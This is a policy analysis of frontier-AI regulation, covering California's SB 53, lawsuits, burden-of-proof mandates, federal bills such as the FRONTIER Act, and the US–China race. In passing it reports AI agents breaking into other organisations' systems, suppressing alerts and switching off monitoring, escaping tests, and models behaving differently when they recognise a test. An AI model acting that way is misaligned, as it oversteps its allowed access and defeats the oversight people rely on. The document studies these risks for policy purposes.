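Defenders of SB 53 can say that it was always meant to work mainly through disclosure rather than fines, with customers, journalists and courts punishing companies that are careless. The events of 2026 give this view some support. OpenAI had paused part of its training and tightened its controls before Bonta opened his investigation, when it faced no likely statutory fine.

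Court orders can also cost far more than fines. Ten Californian cities and counties sued paint manufacturers for creating a public nuisance with lead paint, and in 2014 a trial court ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion towards removing the danger. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019, after 19 years of litigation. That is slow for an industry that releases new models every few weeks, and directors may give little weight to a payment they expect to make 19 years after a decision.

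Other plaintiffs are trying to bind the whole industry with a single case. In November the campaign group Public Citizen and three other organisations accused Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of unfair competition, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They want a court order rather than damages, arguing that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent further harm. An order against all five would come closer to a uniform rule than Bonta's suit can. But private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property themselves, and judges may hesitate to impose safety rules that legislators have not passed.

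The same complaint cites Anthropic's IPO filing, in which the company warned investors that a catastrophe could cause more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. No developer could pay damages on that scale, which limits what any lawsuit can do.

Customers seem to have been forgiving. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in the quarter when it disclosed its models' break-ins. A director at Alder would therefore not conclude that an accident ruins a company, at least when several rivals have had similar accidents.

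Lawsuits can also penalise companies for being candid. Bonta used OpenAI's own publications against it, including a report in October that its internal agents could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, as well as incidents that OpenAI admitted to his investigators. A rival that had looked less hard for such problems, or recorded less, would have given him less evidence. Companies that publish safety reports voluntarily may conclude that it is safer to publish less. A duty to report would weaken that incentive, because failing to report would also be an offence. However, the duty in SB 53 did not apply to the incident that mattered most in the law's first year.

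## Rules that make developers prove safety before they proceed

California sued OpenAI only after the company's agents had broken into other organisations' systems. A burden-shifting mandate would apply earlier, because a developer would have to show that the risk was acceptable before proceeding. No American law imposes such a rule on frontier developers, so the case for one relies on proposals, the theory of racing and experience in other industries.

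### From trigger to decision

Suppose Congress has passed such a mandate, and Alder wants to release the model that answered fifty-five of its hundred laboratory questions. The rule must first specify whether Alder has to apply at all. A trigger based on Alder's own test results would give the company a reason to test less rigorously, much as Anthropic's old thresholds put pressure on its staff to find that models fell short of them. A trigger based on computing power or spending would be harder to manipulate, and an agency could check it without examining the model.

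The trigger also determines when Alder must apply. If Alder needs permission only to release a model publicly, it can still, without permission, train the model, store weights that thieves might want and use the model to build the next one. The proposal in *Affirmative safety* covers development as well as deployment.

Under that proposal, the regulator lists the dangers and sets a maximum probability for each. The paper's illustrative values are 1 in 100,000 for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons and for loss of control, 1 in 10,000 for a widespread rise in discrimination, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. The paper gives no time period for these values. A real rule would need one, because if every release could carry a risk of 1 in 100,000, a hundred releases a year could add up to a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000.

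Alder could support its case with several kinds of evidence:

- **Behaviour.** Testers record what the model does across many situations, including when experts attack it.
- **Internals.** Alder shows that it can tell what goes on inside a model. For example, it might have to pick out the deceptive models among a hundred that give identical answers, using only tools that read their internal workings.
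- **Training.** Alder shows that its way of building the model rules out certain behaviour, ideally with a mathematical proof.
- **Organisation.** Alder documents its security, its emergency plans and its safety culture. International teams already assess safety culture at nuclear plants through interviews, surveys and observation.

Someone other than Alder then judges the evidence. Advocates of mandatory audits before release want an independent body to check each model against a government standard, and a regulator that can refuse permission to release it. They want the auditor to examine the product customers will receive, including the software around the model, because that software can give the model abilities it lacks alone.

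Finally, the rule must specify whether Alder may go ahead if the agency has not objected by a deadline or must wait for approval. Only the second default fully shifts the burden of proof. It also lets a slow or hostile agency block a model by doing nothing, so a fair rule would need deadlines and a right of appeal. To ease the delay, the regulator could allow a release to selected users in the meantime, like the one Anthropic chose for Mythos Preview.

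### Why permission changes the race

A fine leaves the reward for going fast in place. Requiring permission removes it, because a company earns nothing from a model it may not sell, and selling a frontier model without permission is hard to hide. In the prisoner's dilemma between Alder and Birch, going fast alone was worth 4 because Birch's model reached customers while Alder was still testing. If neither company can sell an untested model, neither can get that payoff.

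The two companies would still race to get permission first, but a shortcut could now delay them. Suppose Birch saves six weeks by skipping some tests, and a rejected application sets it back twenty weeks. Skipping the tests saves time on average only if the chance of rejection is below 30% (6 ÷ 20). As the market grows, each week of delay costs Birch more in lost sales, so the penalty rises without any action by legislators. If the regulator is competent, the company with the best evidence gets to market first.

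The reasoning is weaker for gains that do not come from customers. Birch could use an unapproved model internally to speed up its research, and outsiders might never know. A rule on training or internal use would need inspectors with access like METR's at Anthropic and a regulator able to act on their findings.

### From reporting to prior approval

In 2024, California nearly adopted SB 1047, a stricter law than SB 53. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure the weights, write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties. But the developer would have judged that risk itself, without needing anyone's permission, and the attorney general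 would have had to prove in court that it had broken the law. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings.

The bill's author, Scott Wiener, has since won a seat in Congress and wants federal fines for developers that violate independently verified safety standards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Congress has many competing proposals. The mildest provision discussed here comes from the policy framework of Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee. It would require developers to report safety incidents promptly, but not to prove that their models are safe. These incidents include loss of control over agents, failures of critical safeguards and unsafe attempts at recursive self-improvement,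 in which AI systems design better AI systems.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department could halt a model only by asking a federal court in Washington to do so, and no other federal agency could suspend one, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. Amodei's essay listed four dangers that could justify blocking a model, but the bill leaves out the fourth, automated research that speeds up the other three.

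The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of the federal bills. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026). It goes further than the state laws in one respect, because a new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks. Larger developers would have more duties. Those in the top tier, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a government-licensed verifier.

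The verifier decides whether the developer's precautions are adequate. Under the bill, they are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is a much looser standard than the one in *Affirmative safety*. Suppose Alder's model would be worth $50 billion to society and carries a 1% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes, although its 1% risk is a thousand times that paper's limit of 1 in 100,000.

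If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem if there is time. The order lapses after 45 days at the latest.
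2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence supports the order".
3. The Secretary can replace the provisional order with a final one, which needs a written finding and lasts 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding on the current facts.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in federal court in Washington, but the order stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it.

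If Alder asked for a hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary took the full 30 days, only five days would remain to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day. An order would also apply to versions Alder had fine-tuned and, generally, to new models it had trained largely on the suspended model's outputs.

The burden of proof is therefore on the government, which must show that the danger is imminent. Alder's doubtful fifty-five would hardly justify an order. The July break-in would probably have counted as a reportable loss of control, since the bill does not require anyone to be hurt. But Commerce could have suspended the models only if it had also found a risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on LessWrong, summed up the design in the heading "We can see a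 lot, but still only act on large events". Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes licensed verifiers, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

Senate negotiators discussed a rule that would have moved part of the burden of proving safety to developers. According to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, companies would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. A few days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary might also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, and to send government auditors to test its products.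 Reuters could not establish what "reasonable" would mean. Nobody had published a text by mid-September, and the negotiators still disagreed about who would run the tests, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

A bill from Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, would make federal testing compulsory. The Energy Department would set up a programme within 90 days to test the most powerful systems for dangerous behaviour, and companies that did not comply would pay at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

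The strictest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026. It would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's criteria for superintelligence include a system's ability to accelerate AI research, to enter secured systems without authorisation and to keep operating when a human tries to shut it down. Models have already done the first two, so the ban would cover existing products if one criterion were enough, but far fewer products if all were required.

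| Proposal | What the government could do | Who must prove what | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantwell's framework, on incidents | Receive reports | Nobody has to prove safety | A policy framework |
| SB 1047 | Sue the developer | State: the developer broke its duties | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| Anthropic's draft | Ask a judge to halt a model | Commerce: a near-term risk of mass harm | Private draft, which Anthropic said it would revise |
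| FRONTIER Act | Suspend a model, for up to 90 days per final order | Commerce: an imminent catastrophic risk | In a House committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
| Senate draft | Demand proof, test models, block releases | Developer: reasonable precautions; burden in court unsettled | Talks stalled in September |
| Hawley's bill | Test models and fine companies that do not comply | Developer must take part in testing | Sent to a Senate committee in September 2025 |
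| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced development | No proof of safety lifts the ban | Introduced in both houses |

None of these proposals would clearly make every covered developer prove a fixed level of safety before release. Under the most detailed bills, the government has to show danger. On 16 September, twenty organisations asked the Senate's leaders to go further, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They wanted binding standards set by the government rather than the companies, and compulsory, independent audits.

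All the pending bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. On 29 September it was unclear whether senators could introduce a joint bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a combined package ready for a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By 1 December Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to Politico (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Her version would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement.

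Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI. By Lau and colleagues' count, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats, so overriding a veto there would take at most 31 Republican votes rather than the 40 Wiblin gives.

### No agreed proof, and few people to judge it

Nobody has settled what would prove a frontier model safe, and testing alone is a hard way to do it. If a model passes n independent trials without a failure, an analyst can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show a rate below 1 in 100,000 by testing alone, Alder would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. Those trials would also have to resemble real use, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

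*Affirmative safety* concedes much of this. When it appeared in 2024, research on models' internals had not produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument, and nobody knew how to guarantee that a powerful model reports its beliefs accurately. Past success is also weak evidence of safety. The paper quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who studied the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger and called the seal damage that earlier flights had survived "warnings that something is wrong". Developers whose models have escaped from tests without killing anyone are in a similar position.

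Supporters of a mandate reply that this uncertainty exists with or without the rule, and that somebody has to bear it. Regulators of aircraft, drugs and nuclear power also began before the science was mature, and their demands helped the science develop. The American nuclear regulator did not publish its numerical safety goals until 1983, decades after the first commercial reactors opened.

The reply is weaker if no developer can meet the standard. A strict regulator would then effectively ban frontier models, and a lenient one would accept whatever evidence companies could supply. People who think the next generation of models could kill millions may welcome the ban, but they should argue for it openly. Others could start with a standard that a careful developer can meet today and raise it on a fixed schedule. The first approvals would mean only that a developer had done the best checks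 known at the time.

Judging the evidence requires experts, and the government employs few of them. The FRONTIER Act would give a new official 180 days to write three sets of rules. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on LessWrong, criticizes how little the act does to set up the office that would carry it out.

The sponsors would address this by licensing outside verifiers. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers licensing to fixing detailed technical standards in law, because capabilities and best practices change. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. But the developer hires its own verifier and could look for a lenient one. The bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits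 over catastrophes unless they commit wilful misconduct. Verifiers would therefore mainly fear losing their licence, and revoking it after a catastrophe would be too late to prevent the harm.

An understaffed agency that has to find a danger before it can act lets nearly everything through, while one that has to give permission first either delays every developer or approves cases it has not understood.

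### Capture and paperwork

Critics such as Sacks fear that costly rules protect the largest companies. A high threshold reduces this problem. If a full safety case cost $100 million, that would be 1% of the $10 billion a developer must spend on AI to enter the FRONTIER Act's top tier, and a start-up would pay nothing. The bill lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them, so coverage could shrink even as better algorithms make dangerous models cheaper to build.

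Capture could also affect the standard itself. Few people outside the companies understand frontier models well, so regulators would probably borrow the developers' tests and recruit staff who hope to return to the industry. A standard that Alder and Birch wrote together could still stop them from undercutting each other on safety, but they would have chosen the level of safety it required.

A related worry is that developers could meet the requirement with paperwork alone. Alder could hire a team that is good at writing safety cases while its engineers carry on as before. The worry has some support from the chemical industry, where outside certification of companies' management systems had no discernible effect on their emissions. A regulator is harder to satisfy with documents if it tests models itself, as the Senate negotiators discussed, or if it sometimes refuses approval.

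### What delay cost in drug regulation

The best evidence on the harm caused by delay comes from American drug law, which changed abruptly in 1962. From 1938, companies had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but they could sell it after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly told the company applying to sell the sedative thalidomide that its application was incomplete, and each time the 60 days started again. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries but in very few in the United States.

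Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. Companies now had to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, and they had to wait for the agency's approval.

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that about 41 new drugs a year had reached the American market from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He attributed the fall to the law and estimated that, on balance, it hurt consumers as much as a 5–10% tax on all prescriptions. Other economists have doubted that the law caused the whole fall. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which at first had no such law. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research had dropped about sixfold in America and about threefold in Britain. The difference suggests that the law had a large effect, though a smaller one than Peltzman estimated.

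The new standard also had benefits. The FDA applied it to drugs that companies had been selling for years under the old rule, and by 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Peltzman thought the savings from avoiding such drugs were small, but his method could capture little of the benefit of preventing a disaster.

Later evidence suggests that delay depends heavily on how many reviewers an agency has. From 1992, Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for faster reviews. Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs the agency approved and later withdrew had caused the loss of at most about 56,000. Officials have more to fear from approving a drug too soon than too late, because the victims of a dangerous drug can be identified, while patients who die waiting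 for a drug rarely know that it could have saved them.

An AI regulator would face the same temptation. But the harm from a bad drug falls mainly on the people who take it, while a catastrophe from a frontier model could kill people who had never used it. Suppose a two-month delay costs society $2 billion in lost benefits and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The delay is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.2 percentage points. Leaving a model in a queue for two months while nobody examines it would not make it any safer.

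The 1962 law also changed both the standard and the default, so the fall in new drugs does not show the effect of the burden of proof alone. The thalidomide case suggests that an alert official could do a great deal under the old default if she had the power to keep asking for evidence.

### What the burden of proof adds

Most of a mandate's effect on the race would come from features other than the burden of proof. If every developer had to wait 60 days before using a new model to build the next one, as Amodei has proposed, nobody would have to prove anything, but Birch would still gain nothing by skipping the wait. The rule would work because it covered both companies and delayed them before they could benefit from the new model. The power to stop a company that ignored the rule would make it credible, while a fine of 3% of revenue might not.

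The burden of proof matters in doubtful cases like Alder's fifty-five. Suppose that reviews show 20% of new models to be safe and 10% to be dangerous, and leave 70% in doubt. A government that must prove danger can stop only the 10%. If developers must prove safety, 80% have to wait. Anthropic's models pass biology tests that don't settle whether the models are dangerous, which suggests that doubtful cases could be common. If they are, a government that must prove danger can do little to prevent racing, because developers know that it can seldom meet the conditions for stopping a model.

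The burden of proof also affects how much anyone learns about safety. California's suit drew on OpenAI's own reports, so a developer can benefit from testing less when the state has to prove danger. If the developer has to prove safety instead, gaps in its evidence count against it, which gives it a reason to pay for better tests and publish methods that regulators will accept.

A law can divide the burden of proof, as courts do when they separate the duty to produce evidence from the duty to persuade. It could require every developer above a size threshold to submit a full set of evidence and wait while an agency examined it, but require the agency to justify a refusal. The Senate negotiators' idea of demanding proof of reasonable precautions was a step in that direction. Such a law would preserve most of developers' incentive to test without banning every model whose safety nobody can yet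 prove, though it would still let some doubtful models through. Legislators could reserve the full burden of proof for the few models that come close to posing dangers that could kill millions.

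## What happens when a rule covers some developers and not others

An American law that made developers wait for approval would bind OpenAI and Anthropic but leave DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai free to continue. Opponents of regulation can therefore argue that national laws have the same weakness as voluntary promises. A country that restrains its own developers may be the only one doing so, and its legislators may then feel the pressure that Anthropic cited when it dropped its pledge to pause.

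### The objection about China

In the United States, the debate over rules that cover only some developers is nearly always about China. The White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race". *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast episode from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that David Sacks put the American lead at "only six to nine months" and concluded that "every month counts". The argument is that if the United States slowed down and China did not, an authoritarian government could be the one to build the most powerful technology in history. An international rule would remove the problem, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported in November that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

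The administration has sometimes acted as though a few months' delay did not matter. In June 2026 it barred non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to CSIS. It was still debating how to release them when Z.ai published GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 could match Claude Opus 4.8 at tasks that models carry out on their own.

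The objection assumes that the delay would use up the American lead and that Chinese developers would keep their pace if American ones slowed.

### An example in months

Suppose a law covers one developer, Alder, but not its foreign competitor, Elm, and Alder is six months ahead. If Elm keeps its pace, a single three-month stop in Alder's development leaves Alder three months ahead, while an eight-month stop leaves it two months behind. A three-month stop every year uses up the lead in two years.

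A delay in release is different, because Alder can keep building while testers examine the finished model. Its lead in the laboratory stays at six months, but customers see a lead of only three.

Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next can set a developer back by less than the wait itself, because research continues with the older model. If the new model would make research 25% faster, Alder loses half a month of progress in a two-month wait, or a month and a half with three such models a year. If the new model would double the speed of research, the same three waits set Alder back six months, which is its whole lead. The rule therefore slows Alder more as AI does more of the research.

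Elm may also slow down when Alder does. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader, because they distil American models and copy methods that American companies have already proven. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not do this. If American developers held each model back for six more months, Chinese developers would also wait six more months to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change.

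ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power or on automated research to shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Each step up in ability takes several times more computing power than the last. If the requirement quadruples every year, halving a developer's computing power causes a one-time delay of six months. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate without an agreement with China.

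That conclusion depends on an estimate of what China would achieve without American models to follow, which nobody can observe. Chinese developers also learn from published research, departing staff and possibly theft, and a delay in release would do little to stop that.

### How large the lead is

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days that open-weight models took to match scores closed models had already reached. The research group Epoch AI uses an index that combines many benchmarks. Barry, also of Epoch AI, compared models on cyberattack skills alone in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, as did the British government's testers at AISI in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The American government's testing centre, CAISI, compared overall ability.

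| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight model (China's Kimi K3.1 Pro) and the closed frontier | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best American open-weight model (Amazon Ergo) and the closed frontier | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
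| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | About 8 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models and closed ones, cyber skills only | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 |
| Barry, 2026 | Best open-weight model and closed ones, cyber skills only | 6 to 7 months |

The comparison between countries is the relevant one for the China objection. The gap between open-weight and closed models matters more for misuse, because nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. An American law could cover Amazon's open-weight model but not Moonshot's Kimi.

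Some reports measure the gap in benchmark points instead of time. Stanford's AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026). *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (Business Times, 2026) reported a 3% difference on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 15% earlier in the year. These figures cannot be compared with a delay in months, because a few points near the top of a benchmark may take a long time to gain.

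Measuring the gap in time has problems too. Developers release models weeks or months apart, so two models rarely have the same score. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, counting from the nearest American model above the Chinese one gives a different answer from counting from the nearest one below. scaling01 prefers to fit a trend line to each group and measure the distance between the lines.

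Benchmarks may also make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says that many developers buy training data for the benchmarks on which they lag, and that Z.ai's model is probably narrower than the leading American ones despite its scores.

All these comparisons use released models. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview from February to June, so its internal lead was longer than its public one. The same can be true in China, where Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

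Estimates of the American lead over Chinese developers run from about three months to eight. A single delay of two months would not use up the lead under any of these estimates, but a rule that delayed American developers by three months every year would before long, unless Chinese developers slowed too. American developers' closest rivals are one another, a few weeks or months apart. A law that covered all of them would remove the pressure they put on each other, and the pressure from China would grow only as the lead shrank.

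America's lead also limits how long a national rule can keep a danger away. 80,000 Hours expects a Chinese equivalent of any leading American model about six months later. If an American regulator blocked a model that was too good at cyberattacks, an open-weight model with the same skill could appear within the year. The rule would give defenders until then to repair their software. It would do more about a danger that comes only from the world's most advanced model, such as a first loss of control.

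### Chips, money and access to customers

The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours. Chinese developers have made up some of the shortfall by renting American chips in other countries' data centres. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this. It requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Beijing threatened countermeasures.

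*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Tom's Hardware) cites a Reuters report that Z.ai has postponed releases because it has fewer chips. American developers have also made their models harder to distil. Tom's Hardware reports that the gap between American and Chinese developers could widen to nine months as a result. Huawei is developing chips that could replace Nvidia's, but its next one moves data to and from memory only about a fifth as fast as Nvidia's Rubin.

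The administration's export policy could narrow the US lead again. Lau and colleagues report that by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, and that Nvidia has since halted shipments of its H200. Trump has suggested selling China Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. A government worried about its lead can protect it with export controls and still regulate at home. If it sells the chips instead, a domestic rule is more likely to endanger that lead.

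China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, partly because most of them give their best models away. If the United States banned Chinese models, as some officials have considered, the companies would lose American customers for their paid services, but criminals could still download the weights.

### Whether a large market can bind foreign companies

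The EU is a test of whether a big market can impose its rules on companies based elsewhere. Its AI Act applies to any developer that sells in Europe, wherever it trains its models.

Some companies have delayed or withheld AI products in the EU. Google launched its Bard chatbot in Europe later than elsewhere in 2023. Meta withheld Llama models that process images in 2024, and Apple kept its main AI features off European iPhones until the spring of 2025. The companies mostly blamed privacy and competition law, since the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice for these models, and no Chinese developer was among the first signatories. The EU later postponed its duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, but not its duties for frontier models.

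Few governments have copied the EU. The think tank Chatham House finds that the "Brussels Effect", the EU's ability to set standards that others follow, has yet to appear in AI. It attributes Europe's shift towards competitiveness to industry pressure, fear of an American backlash and worry about growth. Under the race argument, companies face the same pressures.

A company can comply with a law on sales only in the market where it applies. Suppose Birch earns a fifth of its revenue in Europe, and a European rule delays each model by two months at a cost of 2% of the sales affected. Delaying everywhere would cost Birch 2% of its revenue. Delaying only in Europe would cost 0.4% and let Birch keep racing in every other market. Leaving Europe would cost 20%, so Birch will probably comply there and nowhere else. Companies are more likely to follow European law elsewhere when a separate version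 costs more than it saves, which is more likely for a test done once before training ends than for a delay or a filter. The law does not cover a model that a company trains outside Europe and uses only internally.

American rules would have a wider reach, because most frontier developers train their models or have their headquarters in the United States. The rules could cover development as well as sales.

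### What binds Chinese developers

Chinese developers work under more binding rules than the objection implies. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering the Chinese public a chatbot that could influence public opinion. No American law requires this kind of prior approval for frontier models. However, the assessment focuses on issues such as political content, discrimination and privacy, and the rules exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in China. They also set no threshold for loss of control or for help with biological weapons.

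Voluntary promises partly fill the gap when a rule doesn't cover every developer. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, pledged to test their models for dangers and to maintain safety teams, but the pledge has no penalty. Developers' conduct does not always follow their promises. Z.ai never published the framework it had promised at Seoul, yet it held back the GLM-5.3 weights.

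An American legislator therefore cannot count on China to match a strict American rule. But the Chinese government does restrict its developers. It can already stop a release, and it could choose to add catastrophic risks to its assessments.

### What the US–China talks have produced

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses Trump's term "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next exchange was due by November.

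A channel between Washington and Beijing would help with accidents like those of the summer. If an American company's AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure, Washington could tell Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. But an investor asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* what would count as an incident and who would answer at each end.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards he told CNBC they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI, but VOA found no written statement of this. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's state news agency reported that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control. TVN24's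 *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI* reported that Trump told journalists the next day that the two sides would create some joint safety mechanisms, but he did not describe them.

Two months of talks between the United States and China have produced a plan for a hotline and a spoken understanding about weapons. Neither limits how fast developers in either country may go. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future. According to Chatham House, this is because the United States can regulate its own industry without a treaty, and China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to its developers' weights and training. The next chance for the presidents to meet is the G20 summit in Miami in December.

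### State laws against a national rule

Partial coverage is also a problem inside the United States, where three states have laws on frontier models and the rest have none. The administration sees these laws as a burden in the race with China and has tried several ways to displace them.

In 2025 Congress considered but dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funds for states whose laws the administration considers onerous. The order cannot cancel a state law, which only a court or an act of Congress can do. In March 2026, according to CSIS, the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would preempt the states' laws. The Great American AI Act and Anthropic's draft bill would both have overridden some state laws.

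The elections of November 2026 made this much less likely. Democrats won both houses of Congress. Lau and colleagues report that they also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments. According to the legal news site National Law Review, Democratic proposals generally treat federal rules as a minimum that states may exceed. Trahan's rewritten FRONTIER Act would displace only weaker state laws.

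The Democrats cannot easily pass a strong national rule either. With 56 senators, they need four Republican votes to reach the 60 that most Senate bills require, and Trump can veto bills until January 2029. National Law Review advises companies to keep complying with state laws rather than wait for Congress to remove them.

### When a weaker national rule is better

Whether a national rule does more than a state rule to stop a race depends on which developers each covers and whether the penalty is large enough. The table applies four rules to the prisoner's dilemma between Alder and Birch, where a company is careful only if the expected penalty is above 1.

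| Rule | Expected penalty for going fast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| National, covers both | 0.5 | Both go fast and earn 1.5 each |
| National, covers both | 1.1 | Both are careful and earn 3 each |
| State, covers both | 1.5 | Both are careful and earn 3 each |
| State, covers only Alder | 1.5 | Alder is careful and earns 1; Birch goes fast and earns 4 |

A weaker national rule is better than a strong state rule that Birch can avoid, as long as the national penalty is above 1. The national rule is worse if its penalty is below 1 and the state rule already covers both companies. In a stag hunt, even a national penalty of 0.5 may be enough.

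The American state laws mostly cover the same companies, and a frontier developer could hardly give up its customers in California to escape the state's rules. A national law that copied SB 53 and replaced the other state laws would therefore cover few additional developers, and it would end the audits Illinois requires. A state rule that applied only to models trained in that state would be easier to avoid, because a developer could train elsewhere.

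The federal government can also do things that states cannot. It controls chip exports and the classified knowledge needed to test for nuclear danger, and it can negotiate with Beijing. A federal order could stop a model nationwide, and the administration's lawyers would have no reason to challenge it in court. These are good arguments for a national rule with real powers, but not for one that only requires disclosure and prevents states from doing more.

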